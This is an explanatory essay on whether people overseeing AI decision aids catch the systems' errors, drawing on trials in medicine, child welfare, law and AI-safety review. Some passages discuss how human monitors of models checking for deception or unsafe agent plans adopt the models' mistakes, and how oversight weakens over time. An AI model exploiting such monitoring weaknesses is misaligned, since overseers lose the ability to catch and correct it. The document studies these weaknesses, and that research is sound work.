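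Turner wants analysts to be able to explain how their conclusions would change if they had chosen the alternatives. With four choices of two options each, an agent can run all 16 analyses. If the advisory service meets the 3% to 4% threshold in 15 of them, it hardly matters who made the choices. If it meets the threshold only when productivity means yield per hectare, the board has to decide what it meant by productivity, which neither the analyst nor the agent can determine from the data.

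## Whether people override the system when it is wrong

Neither option was wrong in the farming trial. When only one answer is right, people have to accept the system's correct suggestions and override its wrong ones. They fail at both, and their needless overrides do more damage when the system is more accurate.

### How good overriding has to be

Let *a* be the share of cases in which the system's suggestion is right. Let *r* be the share of wrong suggestions that the person corrects, and *w* the share of right suggestions that the person spoils by replacing them with a wrong answer. The person's final accuracy is

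a(1 − w) + (1 − a)r

and it exceeds the system's own accuracy only if

(1 − a)r > a·w.

Suppose the system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the person corrects 20 of the 50 errors (*r* = 40%). If they also change 20 of the 950 right suggestions to wrong answers (*w* = 2.1%), overall accuracy stays the same, so they improve it only if *w* is below 2.1%. Rejecting a wrong suggestion counts toward *r* only if the person then finds the right answer.

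The margin shrinks quickly as the system improves:

| System's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors corrected, if r = 40% | Overriding helps only if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 10% |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 0.4% |

The condition is equivalent to r/w > a/(1 − a). At 95% accuracy, a person has to be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong suggestion as to spoil a right one, and at 99% accuracy, more than 99 times as likely.

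If leaving an error in place does ten times as much harm as replacing a right answer with a wrong one, the left side of the inequality grows tenfold, and the limit at 95% accuracy rises from 2.1% to 21%. A child protection agency may therefore reasonably accept many needless overrides. But it then has to show that its staff catch the serious errors, because they could be less accurate overall than the system.

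The override rate alone doesn't show whether people pass the test, because researchers have to know which suggestions were wrong to find *r* and *w*. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff who use RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, agree with it 96.8% of the time. The staff look far too trusting because only 18% of the tool's positive predictions are correct, but it may be right about nearly everyone it rates as low risk, and agreeing in those cases would be sensible.

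### Physicians with a failing AI

In a randomized trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers cut the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

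When the AI was most reliable, the physicians would have scored about 90% by accepting every suggestion. They scored 81%, so they must have replaced at least a tenth of its right answers with wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes. In the last block every suggestion was wrong, so every right answer was a correction and *r* was about 58%. Many physicians were therefore rejecting individual suggestions without concluding that the system had failed. Neely doesn't give the physicians' accuracy without AI, so we can't tell how many of the remaining errors the AI caused.

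One group had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called *cognitive forcing*. This didn't improve their performance. In the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This is surprising because the doctors in Campagner and colleagues' datasets tended to stick to a diagnosis they had already made, which should protect against an AI that is always wrong. With only 48 physicians, the difference may be partly chance.

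The trial tested one skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the physicians were still in training. The AI also failed more abruptly than most systems do in practice. A slower decline would probably be even harder to notice.

### Reviewers who make the model's mistakes

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied people who check AI systems. The team collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was being deceptive or whether an AI agent's plan was safe. A committee's answer was the most common answer among its three members.

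Some people worked without help. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, each with a short reason. The candidates appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, so that people wouldn't simply defer to its favorite. Shi and colleagues' percentages work out as follows for every 1,000 questions:

| | Questions | Committee right without help | Committee right with the list |
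|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong | 347 | 127 (36.7%) | 71 (20.6%) |
| Sonnet right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| Total | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

Overall accuracy barely changed with assistance, but the assisted committees were right much less often on the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Replacing Sonnet's answers with theirs would correct 71 errors but introduce 107 new ones, so accuracy would be lower than Sonnet's alone. A perfect chooser, which picks the right answer whenever Sonnet or the committee has it, would score 78.0% with the unassisted committees but only about 72.4% with the assisted ones.

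A second kind of help gave a similar result. Gemini, Google's model, divided each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Committees' accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. In one question set, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

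Listing alternatives did little to help people reject a wrong first choice. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked from the list found the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception, and 16% on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. Picking at random would have found it at least a third of the time. Sonnet's reasons for its first choice may have been more persuasive, or people may have been drawn to the same wrong answer for their own reasons.

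Shi and colleagues ran the conditions in separate rounds and can't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also defined Sonnet's errors by its standalone answers, which didn't always match the suggestions people saw. On two sets of questions, the standalone model could search the web but the assistant couldn't. Accuracy also fell outside these sets, though. On unsafe detailed plans, which a safety reviewer is there to catch, committees' accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with the list.

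### Child-welfare workers and the faulty scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline workers a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. The score reflects the risk that authorities will later place a child outside the home, or that someone will call about the child again. The worker decides whether the county investigates. If the placement score is 18 or higher, the tool flags the call, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

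A glitch then fed the tool wrong inputs, including zeros where a family had a record. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the workers saw. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. The investigations supported their judgment. Among the families investigated in this range, the county opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others.

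The workers' decisions followed the tool's scores more closely after its introduction than before, so they hadn't simply ignored it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear the allegation and open the family's records, which showed the history that the tool had missed. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is not known whether people who start the job with the tool would do as well.

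Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the calls that the glitch had wrongly flagged, but they also declined 34% of all flagged calls. Most of these overrides were therefore unrelated to the glitch. They were not necessarily mistakes, since the score covers only part of what a worker has to consider.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) returned to the data in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, using a regression that controlled for the type of allegation, the worker and the month. They again found that workers compensated for scores that were too low, but they also found a slight tendency to go along with the tool where it required a supervisor's approval. They warn that the glitch didn't affect calls at random. Among calls with the same corrected score, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score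 was too low. If workers had only been correcting for the error, the odds should have been equal, so these calls were probably more worrying in other ways too.

In another American county, workers seem to have paid the scores less attention. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers noticed very high or low scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. When they disagreed with a score, they seldom changed their decision to match it. They said that the tool gave too much weight to the family's past and had no information about the family's circumstances. Such workers avoid many of the tool's errors, but they also gain little from it when it is right.

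### Law students and cited evidence

When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can rule for the other side by *default judgment*. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements and links each recommendation to highlighted passages in the case files. It uses GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

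They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it, after 80 minutes of training. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time. The table gives the accuracy for four of the requirements:

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawsuit met the deadline, counted from the last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% |
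| Evidence supports the balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Evidence supports the debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| The request doesn't exceed the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Averaged over all seven requirements, the students with the assistant were right about 94% of the time, and the assistant alone about 93%. The students did better than the assistant on six of the seven, though not significantly. Their overrides therefore seem to have helped, but only slightly. These students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few that students without it avoided.

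Gains were largest when students had to search many pages for a single fact, since they could check a highlighted date in seconds but might need minutes to find it themselves. A passage in a court file is also itself evidence, so students could judge the assistant's recommendation without judging its reliability.

Few cases had defects, so the trial is weaker evidence about catching them than about overall accuracy. The clearest gain was in requests for too much money. Students alone rejected 61% of the 18 such requests, and students with the assistant rejected 94%. For the 19 cases with a defective address, the rejection rate fell from 68% to 63%, a difference of one case. The students had ten minutes per case and a checklist, so court staff with four minutes might check fewer citations.

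### How well experts can tell good advice from bad

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) directly measured whether people can tell a system's errors from its correct output. Twelve experienced teachers scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, then saw an AI's scores and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones. Given a planted error and a sound score, one could tell which was the error from the teachers' agreement ratings 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

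Even at 77%, the inequality is hard to satisfy. Suppose people's suspicion of right and wrong suggestions follows two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give that figure. Someone who overrides often enough to reject 40% of the wrong suggestions will then also reject about 10% of the right ones. If every rejected error becomes a right answer, they will break even with a system that is 80% accurate and lower the accuracy of a better one. To break even with a system that is 95% accurate, they would have to override so rarely that they caught less than 3% of its errors.

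The task was also easier than real oversight in some ways. The planted scores were at least two points off on a five-point scale, and Dong and colleagues removed errors that the experts couldn't have verified from the video. They had told the experts that the assistant could be wrong. On the unaltered items, the average error in the experts' own scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's comments. People can therefore benefit from advice even when they aren't good enough at spotting errors to act as a safety check on a very accurate system.

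### Overriding too much

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and wrong doses. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts. Expert reviewers considered between 29.4% and 100% of these overrides appropriate. For overrides of drug interaction warnings, the appropriate share ranged from 0% to 95%. All five studies that examined patient harm found more harm after inappropriate overrides.

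A high share of appropriate overrides doesn't show that doctors are choosing well. Suppose 10 of 100 alerts warn of a real danger and a doctor dismisses 90% of alerts without reading them. If that doctor dismisses 81 false alarms and 9 real warnings, 90% of the overrides are appropriate, even though the doctor used no judgment. The overrides also satisfy the inequality, because a system that is right only 10% of the time is easy to improve on. The 9 missed warnings may matter more than the 81 avoided interruptions, depending on what the warnings were about.

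Recorded override rates may also be too low. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* notes that many physicians who seemed to heed an alert later placed the same order again. The researchers therefore counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override.

Doctors override the software less often when it makes overriding hard. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a study of one hospital, mandatory alerts stopped the prescription in 96.9% of cases, warnings in 54.2% and reminders in 1.0%. The hospital used the three levels for different kinds of problem, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making overrides harder. Making overrides harder also prevents some that would have been correct.

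People can make a numerical prediction worse by adjusting it slightly. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly Swiss university students, to predict how American high-school students had done on a math test. Each prediction started from a recommendation by either a statistical model or another person, and the two sources were almost equally accurate. Some participants had to submit the recommendation unchanged. Others could adjust it, which they did 63% of the time. The average error was 17.4 percentiles without adjustment and 18.0 with it, a small but statistically significant difference.

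Participants also adjusted recommendations with large errors less often than the rest (60% versus 64%), and made smaller adjustments when they did change them (9.6 percentiles versus 11.3). This makes sense because a recommendation based on a short profile is furthest off for students who did unexpectedly well or badly for someone with that profile, and participants saw only the same profile.

Being able to adjust the model's predictions made people more willing to use it. They chose it over the human source 66% of the time when they couldn't change its predictions and 73% when they could. An organization might accept slightly worse predictions if its staff would otherwise reject the model.

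### What separates good overriding from bad

The clearest successes came when people had independent information. The hotline workers had the call and the family's records, and the law students had the case files, while Sele and Chugunova's participants had no information that the model lacked. But information helps only people who can interpret it. The physicians could hear the heart sounds and still didn't reliably override the AI.

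*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI coding agents, also suggests that knowledge of the subject helps. Participants who rated their Python skills higher were better overseers, but those who had used AI agents more were not. Overall, participants fixed 27.8% of the "silent" defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, so some of the skill may come from practice on the task itself.

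The best experimental evidence concerns feedback on whether the system was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them in the fifth 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 38% for the right assistant and 48% for the wrong one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

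People generally trusted the assistant at first and lost trust only when they had evidence against it. The questions were hard. Students in a preliminary test got 47% right, when guessing would give 50%. People who know little about a subject can't judge an adviser against their own answers, so they need someone to tell them the correct ones. A specialist may need less feedback, but many specialists, including the hotline workers, never learn what happened in the cases they turned away.

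*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how frequent false alarms can make dismissing alerts a habit. Doctors then overlook real warnings too. When errors are rare, by contrast, people have little reason to check the system and little chance to notice that its error rate has changed. Suppose someone learns the right answer to every case and accepts at most a 5% risk of seeing an increase where there is none. They need about 900 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that the error rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 40%, like the first drop in accuracy in the heart-sound trial, takes about a dozen cases.

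None of these trials varied workload, so the evidence on its effect is indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that the hotline workers had time to look at the records. Worledge and colleagues checked 92 requests for default judgment that a Los Angeles court had granted, and found six with defects that should have prevented a ruling. Law students without AI, who had more time and a checklist, rejected 73% of the cases with such defects. A reviewer who is too busy to open the files has no independent information in practice, even if the files are easy to open.

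### When the system learns from people's choices

Developers often retrain a system on the decisions that people made with it. Suppose, as before, that the system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. People correct 20 of its 50 errors and spoil 10 of its right answers. The record then looks like this:

| | Cases | Recorded answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right suggestion | 940 | Yes |
| Accepted a wrong suggestion | 30 | No |
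| Corrected a wrong suggestion | 20 | Yes |
| Spoiled a right suggestion | 10 | No |

The recorded answers are right in 960 cases, slightly more often than the system was, so retraining on them could help. People's decisions make better labels than the system's own output only if people correct more errors than they introduce. But the 30 errors that people accepted are now recorded as correct answers, and the system will learn to repeat them.

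The record also overstates the system's accuracy, because the two agree in 970 cases and the system therefore appears to be 97% accurate instead of 95%. If people then trust the system more and override it half as often, its apparent accuracy rises to 98.5%, although the system hasn't improved. A developer watching this figure would mistake weaker oversight for progress.

In Dong and colleagues' study, the AI's average error was 0.85 points when measured against the consensus of experts who hadn't seen its comments, and 0.55 when measured against an answer key that a researcher had prepared after reading them. The comments may have made the key more accurate, but they may also have led the researcher to adopt some of the AI's mistakes, so Dong and colleagues rely mainly on the first comparison.

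Shortlists add another problem, because a choice from a list gives no information about answers that weren't on it. Suppose a doctor had picked carcinoma from GPT-4's list for the woman with the blind eye, and no laboratory had examined the tissue. Her case would have been recorded as confirmed carcinoma, and a system trained on that record would have become slightly less likely to suggest melanoma for similar patients.

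Often the decision also determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 calls and its tool gives 300 of them a high score. Children are in danger in 80 of these and in 20 of the other 700. If the county investigates only the high scores, it finds the 80 and may never learn of the 20. A developer who treats uninvestigated calls as safe will conclude that the tool missed nobody. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this mistake by analyzing outcomes only for calls that the county had investigated, but this analysis can't count the endangered children in calls it didn't investigate.

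When workers override a low score and investigate the call, they find out whether the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated around 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores. However, workers pick the calls that worry them, so the results overstate the danger in the calls they don't investigate. Only a random sample of low-scoring calls would give an unbiased estimate. Allegheny's tool partly avoids this bias because it also predicts whether someone will call about the child again, which can happen without an investigation.

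Worledge and colleagues chose not to treat the court's past decisions as correct answers, because lack of time may have distorted them. Instead, three trained law students independently reviewed each case, spending 14.1 minutes on average, and the majority's answer became the label. A system trained on the court's decisions would have learned to approve the six defective requests. New labels cost far more than old decisions, so developers are tempted to use the decisions.

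The same risk applies to language models that learn from human ratings of their answers. Shi and colleagues warn that reviewers' feedback may reward wrong or unsafe behavior if AI help leads them to repeat a model's errors. The next model would be more likely to make those errors, and its reviewers might get their help from a model with the same faults.

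## Designs meant to improve the person's judgment

A strict list prevents some mistakes by removing options. Other designs leave the person free to choose but change what they see or when they see it. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning than with a list, which suggests that such changes can affect performance. Anyone testing such a design has to count needless overrides as well as corrected errors.

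### Criticizing the person's answer

A *critiquing system* checks an answer that the person has already worked out and warns them if something looks wrong. Most decision-support systems instead propose an answer and leave the person to find fault with it. A critiquing system can be useful even with incomplete knowledge, because it can check the parts of an answer that its rules cover and ignore the rest. It also can't draw people toward a bad suggestion, because it doesn't propose answers.

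*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) showed how a bad suggestion can sway people. Thirty airline pilots rerouted flights around storms, ten with each of three versions of a planning program. In the first version, pilots sketched a route and the program calculated its fuel use and arrival time. In the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The third did all this and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

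In one case, the program suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms because it treated the weather forecast as certain. One pilot in the sketching group chose this route, as did three of those who could ask for suggestions and four of those who got one automatically. With groups this small, a difference of one versus four would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

Nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out routes in more than one direction rather than simply accepting the program's bad route, compared with five of the sketchers. Several then rejected the better, western route solely because they found moderate turbulence on it, and chose the program's route without considering how uncertain the forecast was. One of them said afterward that he would have preferred the western route.

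The difference was clearer in another case, although every route the pilots chose was reasonable. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions took the program's route, compared with two of the 10 sketchers. Six sketchers stayed farther from the storm. Drawing the route leg by leg had made them zoom in on the point where it turned toward the storm, and some began to wonder whether the forecast was right.

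But sketchers also missed good routes. In a third case, four of them flew south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer, while 19 of the other 20 pilots went north. Three sketchers had never opened the wind map. A critic that warned them about the wind might have prevented this without proposing a route, but the sketching version only calculated figures and left the pilots to interpret them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the danger of suggestions than of the value of criticism.

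Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a critic, a program that checked the work of medical technologists who were identifying antibodies in blood. Laboratories do this to find safe blood for a transfusion. Across four cases, technologists with the critic made significantly fewer misdiagnoses than those without any support (p < 0.000005). However, because the comparison group had no help, the result doesn't show that criticism works better than a list of suggestions. A critic can also mislead people when it misses an error, since they may assume that work it didn't flag is correct.

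### Judging before seeing the suggestion

Making people answer first is one form of *cognitive forcing*, any step at the moment of decision that makes people think before they settle on an easy answer. Other forms include checklists and enforced pauses. The idea is that people rarely do the extra work of examining each suggestion and instead form a general impression of whether the system is any good. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people generally preferred to avoid mental effort.

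Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replace it with one similar in flavor but lower in carbohydrates. They made each choice from about ten options. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a warning when the AI was uncertain. Others had one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they asked.

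| Picking the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but it prevented only part of the harm, since people without AI still did much better on those meals. It didn't improve accuracy over all meals, because an apparent loss when the AI was right roughly canceled out the gain on its errors. Calculating from the table, we get about 67% accuracy with forcing when the AI was right, compared with about 72% for people who saw its suggestion immediately.

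The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the trial doesn't show that judging first was the effective step. People also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they liked and trusted the system more. A company that chooses between designs by asking users which they prefer may therefore pick one that leaves them worse at handling the AI's errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing mainly helped people who enjoy difficult thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait. The rise among the others, from 3% to 6%, wasn't statistically significant. But both groups improved about equally at picking the ingredient to remove.

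Later results are mixed, and professionals seem to respond differently from online volunteers. In the heart-sound trial, physicians who judged first did worse than the others once the AI was wrong every time. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews two studies in which radiologists who gave their own reading first used the AI's advice less, even though the AI was more accurate. It also cites an experiment that found no significant difference in accuracy between judging first and seeing the AI's advice first. Asking for a first answer can be useful even if it doesn't improve the final one, because it lets a hospital count the correct diagnoses that doctors abandoned after seeing the AI's advice.

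### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller argues that recommendations make people fixate on one hypothesis, and proposes *evaluative AI* instead. The system may help narrow the options, but it doesn't recommend one. It shows evidence for and against each hypothesis the person wants to consider. According to the research Miller draws on, this is closer to how good decision-makers already work. They use intuition to find a few likely explanations, then weigh the evidence. Comparing options takes time, so Miller recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes.

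In a survey during one of Miller's talks, all but three of more than 100 people preferred an adviser who works this way to one who announces an answer and defends it. That shows the idea is appealing, but people may feel differently after using such a system for a whole working day.

Le and colleagues built a version that measures evidence with a quantity called the *weight of evidence*. For a piece of evidence *e* and a hypothesis *h*, it is

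weight = log [P(e | h) / P(e | ¬h)]

where ¬h means that *h* is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and zero means that the evidence makes no difference. Adding the weight to the logarithm of the odds before seeing the evidence gives the logarithm of the odds afterward.

Suppose a third of the houses in a town are expensive, so the odds that a given house is expensive are 1 to 2. Excellent construction appears in 60% of expensive houses and 15% of the others, so it is four times as common among expensive houses. Its weight is therefore log 4, or 1.39 with natural logarithms. A house with excellent construction has odds of 4 to 2 of being expensive, which is a probability of 67%. Now suppose the house is also old, as are 20% of expensive houses and 40% of the others. Old age is half as common among expensive houses, so its weight is log 0.5,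 or −0.69, and the probability falls to 50%.

Adding the weights like this assumes that age and construction are unrelated both among expensive houses and among the others. If well-built houses usually have good kitchens, a system that adds a weight for each counts some of the evidence twice, as people do when they neglect correlation.

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence but not the answer. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the model's answer. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

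| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence only, answer hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the task, in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Over-reliance: agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance: disagreed when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between people's confidence in their answer and the result, which counts as 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. The third group scored significantly better than the other two, and the extra evidence didn't slow people down. But the gain was small. Even the best group scored slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always reporting 50% confidence.

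Whether the third design improves decisions also depends on how often the model is wrong. People who saw all the evidence agreed with the model's wrong answers 20.6 percentage points less often than people who saw its answer, and with its right answers 6.6 points less often. If those rates held for other models, and every avoided error became a right answer, the design would help only with a model that is wrong more than 24% of the time. People might rely more on a better model, though. The experiment had no group without AI, so it is unclear how much of the "over-reliance" was people reaching the same wrong answers on their own.

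The second design did badly because people couldn't easily tell which price the evidence supported. Many ignored the evidence and used what they already knew about houses. Le and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which showing the explanation without the recommendation helped, perhaps because people could more easily see which answer the explanation supported.

A model's mistakes can still mislead people when its recommendation is hidden. In a smaller follow-up, 95 people explained their choices in writing. For one expensive house, all the evidence shown for a medium price was favorable, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices wrongly chose medium, so the display effectively acted as a misleading recommendation.

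The design also assumes that the right hypothesis is among those shown. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that lets people add and drop hypotheses. Its prototype for diagnosing skin cancer identifies visual features of a mole, such as streaks or a network of pigment, and infers the diagnosis from them. It uses conformal prediction to produce the initial list of diagnoses and shows the evidence for and against each.

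The dermatologist can drag another diagnosis onto the list, correct a feature the model misidentified, or mark a suspicious area it missed. The list then updates. Correcting a feature, for example, may add melanoma as a candidate. In the case of the woman with the blind eye, a doctor could have added the missing melanoma diagnosis and seen the evidence for it.

The freedom to edit the evidence could also make it easier for people to deceive themselves. A doctor who already suspects melanoma might "correct" features until the system agrees, much as the FBI's examiners found points in the Madrid print that they had first seen in Mayfield's. The coverage guarantee applies to lists made in the same way as the calibration lists, so it may fail once doctors edit the evidence. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested the prototype with dermatologists.

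### Comparing independent judgments

The designs described so far all try to influence how a person uses the machine's output. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a design in which one person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer is final; otherwise, a second person decides.

Suppose people are right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are all independent. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

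| First person and AI | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 680 |
| Only the person right | 120 | 96 |
| Only the AI right | 170 | 136 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 912 |

The tree is right in 91.2% of cases. It needs the second person in 290 cases, so each case takes an average of 1.29 human judgments. A vote among people, with a third consulted only if the first two disagree, would be right 89.6% of the time and take an average of 2.32 judgments per case.

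Having one person review the AI's suggestion takes even less work, at one judgment per case. The tree corrects an AI error only if both people are right, which happens 64% of the time, and overturns a correct answer only if both are wrong, which happens 4% of the time. Berger and colleagues didn't test the tree against a single reviewer, but one with those rates would do equally well, though the teachers in Dong and colleagues' study did not come close to them.

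If errors were independent, people who are right 80% of the time could use the tree to improve on any AI that is less than about 94% accurate. Berger and colleagues applied the tree to existing judgments in six datasets, covering skin cancer, fake videos, criminal rearrest and political forecasts. It was more accurate than the three-person vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset. The AI was also more accurate than the individual people, and it tended to make the same mistakes they did.

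The tree can't catch those shared mistakes, because the process ends when the person and the AI agree. Suppose both are wrong in 100 of the example's cases instead of 30, while their individual accuracies stay the same. They then disagree in only 150 cases, and final accuracy falls to 87.0%. Fewer disagreements also make the tree cheaper to run, so an organization that tracked only costs would think the tree was improving while it missed more errors.

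Sending some of the agreed cases to the second person would do more to measure the problem than to fix it. In the original example, about four of every 100 agreed answers are wrong. The second person would dispute about three of those, but also 19 of the right ones.

An organization using the tree can decide which errors to risk, which is an advantage over simple review. It can set the AI's cut-off for calling a mole cancerous so low that the AI flags every mole. The tree then clears a patient only if both people do, which catches more cancers but leads to more unnecessary biopsies. If the cut-off is so high that the AI flags nothing, both people must agree on a cancer diagnosis.

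### Keeping skill and attention over months

The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and the house-price task at most 25. Neither could show what happens to people who use a system every day. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which the better a system works, the less practice its operators get for the moment it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this now applies to people who supervise AI agents. They propose a long list of countermeasures but don't test any of them. The evidence for the main ones varies a great deal:

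| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Record one's own view before seeing the AI's | Tested in short experiments, with mixed results |
| Let people choose when to see the AI's answer | One of the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested |
| Plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them | Researchers have used this to measure attention, but that doesn't show it preserves attention |
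| Regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, enforced breaks | Proposals based on earlier research into automation and fatigue |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more information when more is at stake | New proposal |
| Track whether the AI's style changes as reviewers tire | New proposal |

Planted errors make it possible to measure how good a reviewer is when a very accurate system makes too few errors of its own. With only ten errors, a reviewer who usually catches half could easily catch three or seven. With 100 planted errors, the estimate would usually be within ten percentage points of the truth. The organization has to remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them, and reviewers who learn to recognize them may look for little else.

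Other signals are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviewers who spend less time on each case while approving just as many. This could mean they have stopped paying attention or have become more efficient. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* described staying active in a conversation with an AI agent without really thinking about its content, and the study found no single behavior that reliably distinguished good oversight from bad. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to satisfy the measure.

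How much skill people lose is also uncertain. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain activity during one task is weak evidence of whether a doctor will still recognize a rare disease next year. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that approving an agent's actions demands more than judging search results. This argument gives a reason to expect a problem but does not measure it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) cites research that found people acquired skills better when they trained with partially automated AI. That research concerns people who are still learning, and experienced workers may need something different.

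Of the proposals, regular work without AI addresses the loss of skill most directly, but it sacrifices some accuracy. If AI help raises a doctor's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, working without it on one case in ten lowers average accuracy by a quarter of a point. If the help adds 20 points, the loss is two points, which is a lot to ask patients to accept. Doctors could instead practice on old cases with known diagnoses. That takes time, but it puts no current patient at risk and gives the doctors feedback. It would also show whether their unaided accuracy was falling from year to year.

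## What laws require of the human who decides

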